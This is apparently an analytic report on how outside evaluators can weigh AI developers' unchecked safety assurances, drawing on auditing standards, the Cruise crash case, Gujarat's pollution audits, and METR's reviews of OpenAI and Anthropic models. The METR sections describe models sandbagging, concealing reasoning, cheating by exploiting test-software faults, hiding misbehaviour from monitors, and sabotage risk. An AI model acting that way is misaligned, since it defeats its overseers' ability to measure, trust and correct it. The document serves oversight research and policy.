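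Evaluators could also treat a developer's promise to add safeguards before its next release the way auditors treat statements of intent. No document can prove that managers plan to keep a factory open, so ISA 580 suggests looking at whether they have carried out past intentions, why they chose this plan, and whether they are able to follow it through.

The other evidence that the rule demands is much harder to find. A financial auditor can ask a bank to confirm a balance, or ask customers how much they owe. Customers have their own records and no wish to exaggerate their debts. Few outsiders have any record of how a developer trained its model. A cloud provider could confirm how much computing power it sold, but probably not what the developer rewarded the model for.

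Financial auditors also have detailed rules about what counts as a misstatement. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written after the state's governor asked for expert advice in 2024, recommended a "trust but verify" approach with independent checks on safety claims. But it also pointed to the "lack of rigorous science of AI evaluation". Two competent evaluators could examine the same test results and reasonably disagree about whether the model is safe.

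Even evidence the evaluator obtains directly may be less reliable than in an ordinary audit. ISA 500 cautions that people may follow a procedure differently when an auditor is watching. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, and it would do so in every run where that happened.

Most AI evaluators have less power than auditors. A company that needs audited accounts has a strong reason to cooperate with its auditor, whose refusal to give an opinion would alarm lenders and investors. Brundage and colleagues find that standards for developers' dealings with outside assessors are still at an early stage, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use confidential information. An evaluator who insists on more evidence may not get the work, and one who continues without it can often reach only a conditional conclusion,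 as METR did with OpenAI's assurances.

### Cruise's account of a crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

Cruise met federal, state and city officials the next day. According to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. Cruise's staff didn't describe it to the officials. They planned to play the full video instead, but connection problems probably prevented some officials from seeing it clearly. The written report that Cruise sent to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, also left out the dragging, and Cruise showed journalists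 a video that ended before it.

Cruise had told the officials that another driver caused the first collision, which was true and important. Anyone who confirmed this might have trusted the rest of the account more. Cruise would have found it harder to leave out the dragging if the officials had asked it to confirm, as in ISA 580, that it had provided all the relevant information.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The fines followed in 2024:

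| Authority | Penalty |
|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million |
| US Department of Justice | $500,000 |

In its agreement with the Justice Department, Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. Cruise's law firm, Quinn Emanuel, had earlier blamed poor leadership and mistakes of judgement, and said the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. Cruise had an interest in that conclusion. The admission deserves more weight because it was damaging to Cruise, although Cruise also gained from it because prosecutors agreed to defer the case.

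The fines came to about $2.1 million. General Motors was then losing more than $700 million a quarter on Cruise, or nearly $8 million a day, so fines of that size would hardly have influenced a decision about what to disclose. Losing the permits did far more damage. Cruise took its driverless cars off roads nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the cost of expanding it and growing competition.

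The Cruise case is a clear example of an incomplete safety account, but it can't show how common such accounts are. People know about it because officials discovered the omission. Finding out how often interested parties make false claims requires checking a sample of their claims, including the ones that look fine.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting factories had to submit a yearly environmental audit by auditors they chose and paid themselves. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit. An honest audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, would have cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Some auditors had apparently skipped some of the measurements.

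The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they paid the most accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

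Late in the second year, engineers also repeated readings at some plants under the old system, without telling the auditors in advance. For fine particles in the air, the auditors had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, while the engineers found only 41%. The auditors had put 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the engineers found only 19% in that range. This suggests that the auditors' cluster of readings just below the limit was not simply the result of plants cleaning their emissions only as much as the law required.

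Under the old system, the engineers found 55.7% of readings across all pollutants within the limits, while the auditors reported a share 28.8 percentage points higher. The reform reduced this excess by 23.4 points, or 81%. These figures show roughly how far an auditor's report of compliance could be trusted, if the engineers' readings were correct and auditors never reported a compliant reading as a violation.

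| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that were compliant | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Violations that auditors reported as compliant | 65% | 14% |
| Likelihood ratio of a "compliant" report | 1.5 | 7 |
| Chance that a reading reported as compliant was compliant | 66% | 92% |

Under the old system, a clean report should have made a regulator only slightly more confident that the plant was obeying the law. The true ratios were probably somewhat lower in both columns, because auditors may also have reported some compliant readings as violations. Audits under both systems were accurately labeled "third-party", so a reader can infer very little from that label alone.

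Duflo and colleagues found that auditors who worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at plants under the reformed system, so the improvement in reporting didn't come just from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. The reform also lowered average pollution at these plants by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, mostly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up.

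The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other, because rechecks would be a weak incentive if factories could still hire the most lenient auditor, and higher pay alone wouldn't stop a factory from offering the auditor more on the side. The reform also didn't end false reporting. Auditors at the reformed plants still reported 39% of fine-particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the engineers' checks.

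Gujarat's engineers could repeat the same measurement and compare it with a numerical limit, which AI evaluators often cannot do. The payment problem in AI evaluation is closer to Gujarat's. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) notes that evaluators may face conflicts of interest when the companies they assess pay them or buy other services from them. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms that stop developers from shopping for favourable auditors, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. They also propose a body to oversee the auditors, which could provide something like Gujarat's rechecks.

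### Laws on false assurances and audits

Under California's SB 53, developers can be penalised for some safety claims. Since January 2026, the law has banned materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from a developer's most advanced models, or about how the developer manages those risks. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

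The wording isn't limited to public statements, so it may cover what a developer tells an evaluator in private. Because reasonable mistakes are exempt, an assurance can be wrong and still lawful. But a developer that made no effort to check its facts might struggle to show that its statement was reasonable.

SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for these companies. A company counts as a large developer under the law only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so one maximum fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. The law may do more by making violations more likely to be discovered, since it protects employees who report certain dangers and violations, and the attorney general can demand documents.

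New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. It will let the state's attorney general sue large developers that make false statements or fail to submit required reports. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The higher fine for repeat offenders is sensible because the first penalty didn't deter them.

These penalties make vague statements safer for developers than precise ones. A company's lawyers might replace "the model failed all 400 trials" with "we conducted extensive testing", which is less likely to be false but less useful to an evaluator. SB 53 partly prevents this by requiring developers to publish certain information about their models and safety practices. Evaluators can do more by writing the precise statement themselves and asking the developer to sign it.

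Audits would let outsiders test such statements. When Bommasani and colleagues reported in June 2025, legislators in Illinois and New York were considering bills that included annual third-party audits. Illinois' SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. How much audits add will depend, as it did in Gujarat, on who chooses the auditor, who pays, and whether anyone repeats the work. If developers hire their own auditors and nobody rechecks the results, a clean audit could be nearly as weak as the developer's own assurance.

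### The case for some default trust

An evaluator would still be wrong to ignore what developers say, partly because developers know much more than anyone else about their models, including which tests they abandoned and what alarmed their engineers. Even a statement with little weight as evidence can help an evaluator decide which log to request or which employee to interview.

Ignoring what developers report would also remove their reason to be candid. Suppose one developer publishes test results that reveal 12 weaknesses in its model, and another says only that its model is safe. If an evaluator marks both statements "unverified" and gives them no weight, the first developer has gained nothing and has given its critics 12 weaknesses to cite. It will probably disclose less next time. The evaluator should give the first developer more credit for its specific claims and admissions, without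 assuming that it has listed every weakness.

Anthropic's correction to METR is a reason to doubt the process behind its first answer, but it is also some evidence that the company will recheck its answers and report an unwelcome result. If evaluators treated such a correction as harshly as a lie they had uncovered themselves, developers would learn not to recheck their answers.

People are also somewhat more honest than the theory of cheap talk predicts. Hongbin Cai and Joseph Wang, in *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (2006), had participants play a version of Crawford and Sobel's game for money. Senders revealed more of the truth than purely self-interested players would, and receivers relied more on what they were told. But a developer may have billions of dollars at stake, far more than the few dollars a laboratory participant risks.

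Developers also expect to deal with evaluators again, so they have a reputation to protect, which is a reason to trust them. But Sobel showed in *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) that a dishonest adviser can gain by telling the truth while little is at stake, then lying when it matters most. A good record on minor questions is therefore weaker evidence about the claim that decides whether a model can launch.

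An evaluator could accept routine claims provisionally and check a random 20% of them, as the researchers did with the readings in Gujarat. If a developer made ten false claims, the evaluator would have an 89% chance of checking at least one. But if the developer made only one, the evaluator would have an 80% chance of missing it. The evaluator should therefore try to check every claim on which its conclusion depends, and randomly sample only the others.

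## How AI evaluators have handled developers' claims they could not check

METR assumed that OpenAI had told it the truth about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and both a test result and a forecast depended on that assumption. METR wanted to know whether OpenAI's models might become dangerous over the next six months, either by speeding up AI research more than tenfold or by surviving on their own outside human control. It gave the model 170 software tasks to estimate its time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. The estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR then extended the trend in OpenAI's earlier models and got a pessimistic figure of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It thought even 20 hours would be too little for either danger, so it concluded that the risk was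 very low unless progress suddenly accelerated.

That reasoning fails if the model was hiding its abilities, or if OpenAI knew a much better way to use it. METR couldn't rule out either on its own, so it asked OpenAI. It had first done this in summer 2025 with an "assurance checklist" for an earlier model, GPT-5. METR wrote in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that OpenAI's answers had made it more confident that its results were not misleading. But outsiders could not examine the checklist closely. Lucas Sato, replying for METR in an online discussion, said that METR had left the checklist's specific wording out of the published evaluation, and that none of the omissions affected its conclusions. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR published a summary of OpenAI's answers beside the assumptions they supported, so readers can work out what depends on each answer.

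### Five assumptions and what could test them

METR assumed that training had not taught the model to hide information or otherwise made the results misleading. OpenAI said that nobody had artificially suppressed relevant capabilities and that training had not directly pressured the model to hide misaligned reasoning. If capabilities had been suppressed, METR's estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes would be a minimum, and the forecast would start too low. An evaluator could test for this by training the model further on similar tasks and checking for a sudden improvement. If training had pressured the model to hide its reasoning, METR's search for signs of deliberate underperformance would lose most of its value. An evaluator could look for such pressure in the training code and logs. In an earlier dataset, METR's automated monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples of a model planning to underperform,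 but it could only catch plans that the model wrote down.

METR also assumed that the model was not much better than its predecessors at underperforming on purpose or tampering with tests. OpenAI said that the measured capabilities fitted the trend in effective training compute (the amount of computing used in training, adjusted for improvements in method). It also said that it knew of no particular reason why the model's reasoning would be harder to monitor than METR would assume. METR's summary of this second statement names GPT-5, so it is unclear whether OpenAI also meant the newer model. If these statements were false, METR could no longer argue that a model so unreliable on long tasks would struggle to mislead its testers without leaving evidence. An evaluator could test the first statement against computing records, and the second by instructing the model to carry out a hidden side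 task and measuring how often a monitor noticed.

OpenAI said it knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's core results, and that it had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. METR needed the second assurance because a model's performance depends partly on its scaffold, the software that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. METR tried two other scaffolds, and both seemed to do worse than its own, but it could only try methods it knew about. If an undisclosed method raised the time horizon by half, and the forecast rose in proportion, the pessimistic forecast for April would exceed 20 hours. An evaluator could look for such a method by searching OpenAI's internal test results, rerunning a sample of the tests, and interviewing engineers who use the model every day.

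OpenAI also gave two assurances about the model's opportunities for sabotage inside the company. It said that it did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, and that it did not let the model perform security-critical functions without "some human oversight". The first matters because a model that ran OpenAI's own safety tests might corrupt the evidence METR was relying on, and it would not need a long time horizon to do so. The wording of the second is loose enough to cover an engineer who approves hundreds of actions without reading them. Access permissions and a random sample of approval records would show how much oversight there was.

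METR's last assumption was that its forecast used reasonable inputs. For example, it allowed for OpenAI having a similarly capable model internally 60 days before the release. If the true gap were 120 days, the forecast would be too low. On the faster of the two trends METR discusses, in which the time horizon doubles every four months, the extra 60 days would multiply the pessimistic figure by about 1.4, to roughly 19 hours. Dated results from OpenAI's internal tests would show the true gap, but what OpenAI told METR about it is confidential.

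The nine statements in METR's summary all come from OpenAI, so one misunderstanding within the company could have affected several of them. Some of METR's cross-checks also used information from OpenAI, including scores on other tests. METR's own tests are better evidence because they don't depend on the company's account. For instance, METR gave versions of the model two programming projects that would each take a skilled person more than 20 hours, and the model failed all five attempts at each. These failures are hard to reconcile with much greater ability, unless the model was failing on purpose.

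### When shared incidents reassure an evaluator

METR's own measurements were much less useful when it evaluated a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in June 2026. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with its standard scaffold, for example by exploiting faults in the test software. METR estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. When it excluded the attempts that involved cheating, the estimate was 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. It still judged from the long-term trend and other test scores from OpenAI that the model was not far beyond the best existing systems. METR was now using such scores partly in place of its own measurement, rather than to support it as in 2025.

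OpenAI also updated its answers to an earlier METR questionnaire and told METR about incidents in which the model had misbehaved inside the company. These incidents and METR's own observations showed that the model sometimes cheated and concealed misbehaviour. METR reasoned that if OpenAI had noticed and reported these problems, it would probably notice more serious ones too, and found this reassuring about OpenAI's ability to catch catastrophic misalignment. METR credited OpenAI with monitoring its internal use of the model extensively, sharing what it found, and not training the model's chain of thought in ways that would encourage concealment.

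The incidents OpenAI shared are fairly good evidence that it was candid. If candid companies share such incidents 80% of the time and secretive ones 20%, the likelihood ratio is 4. The incidents are much weaker evidence that OpenAI's monitoring would catch a well-hidden problem, because METR described the misbehaviour as fairly overt, so even mediocre monitoring might have found it. If companies whose monitoring can catch hidden problems would have such incidents to report 90% of the time, and companies whose monitoring catches only clumsy ones would have them 75% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 1.2. That would raise a 50% probability only to about 55%.

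The incidents are also unfavorable evidence about the model. Someone who learns that a bank has caught three of its cashiers stealing may trust its controls more and its cashiers less. Whether the money is safer than they had thought depends on which change is bigger.

METR added that it might become more worried if it saw much less misbehavior from future models, because they might have learned to avoid detection. This is consistent, since seeing incidents can be reassuring about monitoring only if seeing none is at least slightly worrying. But it means an evaluator can't tell whether a year with few or no incidents shows that the model improved or that the monitoring stopped working.

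Telling these apart requires finding problems without relying on the monitoring, as researchers did when they used hospital records to estimate how many RotaShield cases had been reported to VAERS. An evaluator could plant 40 disguised examples of misbehaviour in a company's internal records and count how many the company's monitors flagged. METR had made a similar suggestion in 2025, recommending that Anthropic test its monitors on incidents people had identified and on models deliberately trained to misbehave.

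If California is right that OpenAI missed warning signs before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's monitoring that summer was also less reliable than the shared incidents had suggested.

### Reviewing a developer's own argument

Evaluators sometimes assess a developer's argument that its model is safe, in addition to testing the model. METR has assessed the arguments in Anthropic's reports on sabotage risk, the risk that a model acts on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Another team assessed a Google DeepMind safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

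| | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| What reviewers saw | Unredacted report, internal review, sample test data, private answers | Unredacted report, draft internal review, private answers | Published documents |
| Contact with the developer | Written questions, calls and one interview to check the answers | More than two dozen questions in writing | A clarification at the start and comments on a draft |
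| What they took on trust or had to assume | Estimates of training compute and most checklist answers | Most private answers | What counts as severe harm, and how widely staff use the model |

METR's 2025 review of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 withheld Anthropic's checklist answers but published the questions, which were well designed. In one, METR asked Anthropic to confirm that nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform at any point in training, and that the company had run monitoring that should have detected it. Without the second part, a company that had never looked could truthfully say it had seen nothing. METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, which made a false answer riskier because many more people could contradict it.

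The single employee interview was a weaker check. Anthropic had asked for volunteers with relevant knowledge on its internal chat system, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. If one in five suitable employees knew of something that contradicted the company's answers, one interview would miss it 80% of the time, even if everyone was willing to talk. Ten interviews with randomly chosen employees would miss it 11% of the time. Volunteers may also differ from colleagues who did not volunteer.

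METR could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective compute had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, but questioning Anthropic did affect METR's conclusions. After Anthropic corrected its answer about training pressure on the chain of thought, METR cited that pressure as a reason to doubt that Opus 4 would reveal misaligned motives in its reasoning. METR still agreed that the risk of sabotage was very low, partly because the model's abilities were limited.

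METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the later argument about Claude Opus 4.6, and describes written exchanges but no employee interviews. METR downgraded or dropped several objections after Anthropic answered them privately. For example, METR had doubts about the results of Anthropic's scan for training tasks that rewarded seeking power. Anthropic told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, but that staff had done a basic check of those and found them no more worrying than the rest. METR then downgraded its objection from significant to minor. The public cannot see the evidence that satisfied METR.

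In another private answer, Anthropic admitted to METR that one of its published experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability to complete suspicious tasks unnoticed. This was good news about the model, but it led METR to conclude that other experiments in the report were more likely to contain errors nobody had caught.

METR found one weakness in Anthropic's sabotage report without any private information, by comparing two Anthropic documents. The report stated that none of 16 staff surveyed believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. The other document showed that five of them had originally said this was likely or already possible, and had changed their answers after the company followed up. Anthropic may have cleared up a misunderstanding, but METR noted that the follow-up might also have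 pressured them.

Anthropic revised its argument after METR's first review, and METR withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones. METR published reviews of both versions. METR (2026) recommends reading the review of the original, which shows what Anthropic had argued before METR helped improve the case. METR also acknowledged that it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That evidence doesn't depend on Anthropic's word, though it is weaker evidence about rare problems or the model's behavior inside the company.

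An evaluator can also agree with a conclusion while rejecting the argument for it. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed, but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. The report relied partly on a staff survey, and its summary counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated an important field. Quoting only METR's agreement would therefore wrongly suggest that it found Anthropic's evidence sufficient.

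The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case had far less access. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months. DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals, because this would require both an understanding of its own situation and the stealth of a highly skilled human, and tests suggested the model lacked at least one. The reviewers could not establish whether DeepMind had used this argument when it decided to release the model. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers used their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google.

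The reviewers could still test DeepMind's logic. DeepMind had assumed that people under ordinary supervision cannot cause severe harm without exceptional stealth. The reviewers countered with two accidents. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, but the CrowdStrike failure is a strong counterexample because the update got past the company's controls without anyone hiding anything, and estimated losses were $2 billion or more in Britain alone.

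Outsiders with only public documents can therefore find a bad inference as well as anyone, and they don't risk losing access by publishing it. They are much less able to discover that a factual statement is wrong. METR's questions led Anthropic to correct one of its answers, which reasoning about the published report could not have done.

### Checking whether a company has handed over everything

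Another problem for evaluators who examine records is that the company usually chooses which ones they see. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how they can partly overcome this. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises in July and August 2026, studying the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which it had selected by searching for signs of the attack.

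To find out how much was missing, the investigators used a separate set of records, the agents' messages to each other. They drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of them. A more detailed search by OpenAI found six. OpenAI then repeated the test on about 300 messages and estimated that the selected transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

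OpenAI responded by supplying about 1,200 more transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. This time it chose them with a simple search that the investigators could understand and assess. The investigators, who now had about 1,300 transcripts, traced another random sample of 100 messages. They found exactly where an agent had written 93 of them and identified the likely agent for another six. METR concluded that agents in the new set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. That conclusion is slightly stronger than the sample alone can support, since failing to trace one message in 100 is compatible with a true untraceable share of up to about 5%.

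The test worked because the two sets of records could contradict each other. The investigators had not collected the messages themselves, so the test could not reveal any that were missing from OpenAI's copy. They also relied on one of OpenAI's models to do the tracing, because there was far too much text to read.

OpenAI stated that the transcripts were unredacted. METR noticed no sign of redaction but presented the claim as OpenAI's own. The tracing gives the claim a little support, because if someone had deleted the passages in which agents wrote messages, the investigators would not have found 93 of them. But a deletion anywhere else would have gone unnoticed. To verify the claim, an evaluator could copy a random selection of transcripts directly from the original storage and compare them with the versions it received. This would still depend on nobody having altered the originals, so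 ideally the system would make a tamper-evident record as each transcript was created.

### What each assurance level still assumes

Brundage and colleagues describe what auditors would still have to assume at each of their four AI Assurance Levels. Their cost figures are rough estimates.

| Level | Typical length and cost | What the auditors still assume |
|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | The company's statements are largely true, and its staff do what its documents describe |
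| 2: moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | The areas they sampled are typical, and the company is not actively deceiving them |
| 3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | The monitoring works as intended, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Nobody has found a completely new way to evade the checks, or a flaw in well-studied cryptography |

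At the first level, auditors can run their own tests for dangerous capabilities, but they would miss a training run that nobody told them about. At the second level, they would repeat some of the company's tests and compare its decisions with its policies. This should expose carelessness and cherry-picked results, but not a sophisticated fraud. At the third level, auditors could see all major training runs and most internal records, so a company would have to corrupt the monitoring or conspire with others to deceive them. The fourth level borrows from arms control and would include unannounced inspections and tests for hardware tampering.

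METR's two-week evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max best fits the first level. METR used its own tests along with the company's statements about training. The August inquiry used a second-level method, testing a sample of records, but only for one incident. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues expected the second level to become practical by mid-2026. They thought the third might follow in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027 if serious investment began soon, but they were very unsure about both.

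The levels are useful because "third-party evaluation" can describe almost anything, as the audits in Gujarat showed. But a single level for a whole audit can mislead. METR measured the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max directly but accepted OpenAI's account of how it trained the model, so two claims in one evaluation had very different support. Giving each important claim its own level would be clearer. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that could carry out such audits, including METR, and so have an interest in more auditing. This doesn't make the levels wrong, but others should check the recommendation that every leading developer needs at least a first-level audit.

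### Confidentiality, vetoes and embedded evaluators

Evaluators usually get confidential information only if they let the developer review what they publish. METR's understanding with OpenAI was that the company would review its work to look for trade secrets, not to approve the conclusions. METR reported that OpenAI's reviews of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol did not lead it to change its conclusions or tone. But it acknowledged that OpenAI could legally block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and it warned readers not to treat either evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

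Anthropic had a general right to veto METR's review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report but didn't use it, and METR reworded only one minor point to protect confidential information. Anthropic also let METR announce the review while it was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if it was never published. METR wants future agreements to limit the developer's veto to redactions.

A company's veto over publication distorts the overall picture the public gets from reviews. If evaluators wrote ten reviews, four of them critical, and companies blocked three of the critical ones, the public would see six favourable reviews out of seven. A veto does not necessarily make a single favourable review weaker evidence, because the company would have allowed it anyway. The greater danger for a single review is that evaluators soften it in advance so that the company will let them publish.

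Critics of the August inquiry objected more broadly that nobody should call such an inquiry independent, because OpenAI had set the dates that the investigators could examine, could redact non-public information from their report, and would decide whether to invite them back. Some wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom of official air crash investigators. METR acknowledged in its report that its judgement calls in drafting and negotiating redactions had been affected by its need for good relations with AI companies and its wish not to discourage them from inviting outsiders after future incidents. It also changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. But it stood by its substantive findings and argued that early access for outside researchers set a valuable precedent.

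The critics are right that METR depends on OpenAI's goodwill, and METR's admission of this is credible because it is embarrassing. That dependence is most likely to affect what a report emphasises or leaves out. It is a weaker reason to doubt a specific result, such as the 93 traced messages. METR has also published unwelcome conclusions, including that Anthropic's evidence on automated research was inadequate.

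Money raises a similar concern. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* describes a policy of taking no payment for these evaluations, although companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given METR access to their models and let it use them for free. In the August inquiry, METR's use of OpenAI's models was worth about $400,000. METR could not spend this on anything else, so it was a weaker incentive than a fee would have been, but METR could not have done the work in the time available without the free use.

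Evaluators may soon get longer access. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies embed third-party evaluators, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Embedding evaluators could solve a problem that METR described in June. METR wanted to know whether models were merely getting better at evading OpenAI's monitoring, but it could not find out in an ordinary pre-release evaluation because that would require deep access to internal systems.

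Working inside the company would also give evaluators time to follow up on answers and interview more than one employee. It wouldn't by itself let them choose their own samples, speak to staff in private or publish without permission. Evaluators who work alongside a company's staff for months may also come to see things as the company does. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods before people move between auditing and industry, and at the third level they would require someone other than the company to pay the auditors. The promise of embedded evaluators will be worth much more if the contracts include such terms and prevent the company from removing an evaluator for unwelcome findings.

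### Writing a conditional conclusion

Evaluators who have to rely on some unchecked claims can still reach a useful conclusion if they set out its conditions. METR's conclusion about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could have read like this:

- What we tested: over two weeks, we gave the model 170 software tasks and estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes (75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes). We also searched 81 transcripts for signs of deliberate underperformance and found none.
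- What we assumed: OpenAI told us that training had not suppressed the model's abilities or taught it to hide its reasoning, that it had shared every method known to improve performance drastically, and that it did not rely on the model for critical safety work. We did not verify these statements.
- What would change the result: we would withdraw our conclusion that the risk is very low over the next six months if OpenAI found training pressure on the model's reasoning, if a new method raised its time horizon by half, or if OpenAI gave it unsupervised access to security systems.

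Evaluators leave the last item vague more often than the others. A reader can't tell from a condition such as "if trends hold" when to stop relying on the conclusion. A figure such as "by half" gives the company and its critics something to check. Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 also listed conditions under which its assessment would apply to later models. METR proposed another condition, that no other major AI developer was using a Claude model at scale, because that developer's safeguards might be weaker than Anthropic's. Brundage and colleagues would go further and have an audit's findings lapse automatically once a key assumption no longer holds.

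A time limit also helps. METR's forecast covered six months, so nobody should have cited it as current by the summer of 2026. It is still hard to tell whether the forecast was right. The June estimate of about 11 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol is below METR's pessimistic figure for April, but that estimate counts cheating as failure, and METR did not consider it robust.

Readers have to combine the conditional conclusion with their own view of the assumptions. Suppose a reader thinks each of METR's five assumptions is 95% likely to be true, and treats them as independent. The chance that all five are true is then 77%. If the risk is 98% likely to be low when all five are true, and 70% likely to be low when at least one is false, the overall chance that it is low is about 92%. The assumptions are not independent, since they all rely on OpenAI's claims, so the chance that all five are true is somewhat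 higher than 77%. But if one is false, others probably are too, which makes the 70% too optimistic.

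## What silence, refusal and redaction show

A developer may leave an evaluator's question unanswered, or answer it in private and keep the answer out of the published report. Economists have worked out the strict conditions under which readers can safely assume that a silent developer has something to hide.

### The unravelling argument

Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), asked what buyers should conclude when a seller says nothing about quality. Unlike the speakers in the cheap talk example, who could say anything, the sellers in these papers can't lie, because buyers can check their claims, but they can stay silent.

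Suppose five developers each run the same 100 attacks on their models, and their safeguards block 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 of them. Customers know the five results but not which developer got each one, so they treat each silent developer as average for the silent group. A developer publishes its result if that makes it look better than staying silent.

| Results still unpublished | Their average | Who publishes next |
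|---|---|---|
| 90, 70, 50, 30, 10 | 50 | The developer with 90 |
| 70, 50, 30, 10 | 40 | The developer with 70 |
| 50, 30, 10 | 30 | The developer with 50 |
| 30, 10 | 20 | The developer with 30 |
| 10 | 10 | Nobody |

A developer that scores 90 publishes its result because customers would otherwise assume it had the average score of 50. Once it publishes, the average for the remaining developers falls, which gives the next-best developer a reason to publish too. This repeats until only the worst developer is silent, and customers can infer that its score is the lowest. Economists call this unravelling. If it worked this way in practice, a regulator could treat any refusal to answer as an admission of a poor result, and laws requiring companies to disclose would be unnecessary.

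### Why good developers also stay quiet

The argument assumes that developers lose nothing by publishing their results. Suppose instead that publishing hurts a developer as much as a 25-point drop in its result. The developers with 90 and 70 still publish, but the developer with 50 would be left with the equivalent of 25, which is worse than the 30 that customers assume if it stays silent. Three developers now stay silent, and a customer who assumed the worst of all three would be right about only one of them.

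AI developers have many reasons to disclose little. A detailed test result may show competitors how the safeguards work and show attackers which methods succeed. A company's lawyers may advise it to publish nothing that a plaintiff could quote, and they would probably give the same advice about a good result. Precise promises are also risky, because California can fine large developers that break their own safety frameworks.

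Customers must also know that the information exists. Suppose five more developers never ran the test, cannot prove that they didn't, and would have blocked 50 attacks on average. The developers that blocked 90, 70 and 50 publish as before. Customers can't tell the other two from the five that have nothing to publish, so they rate all seven at about 41. Evaluators are often in the customers' position because they seldom know which tests a developer ran and then abandoned.

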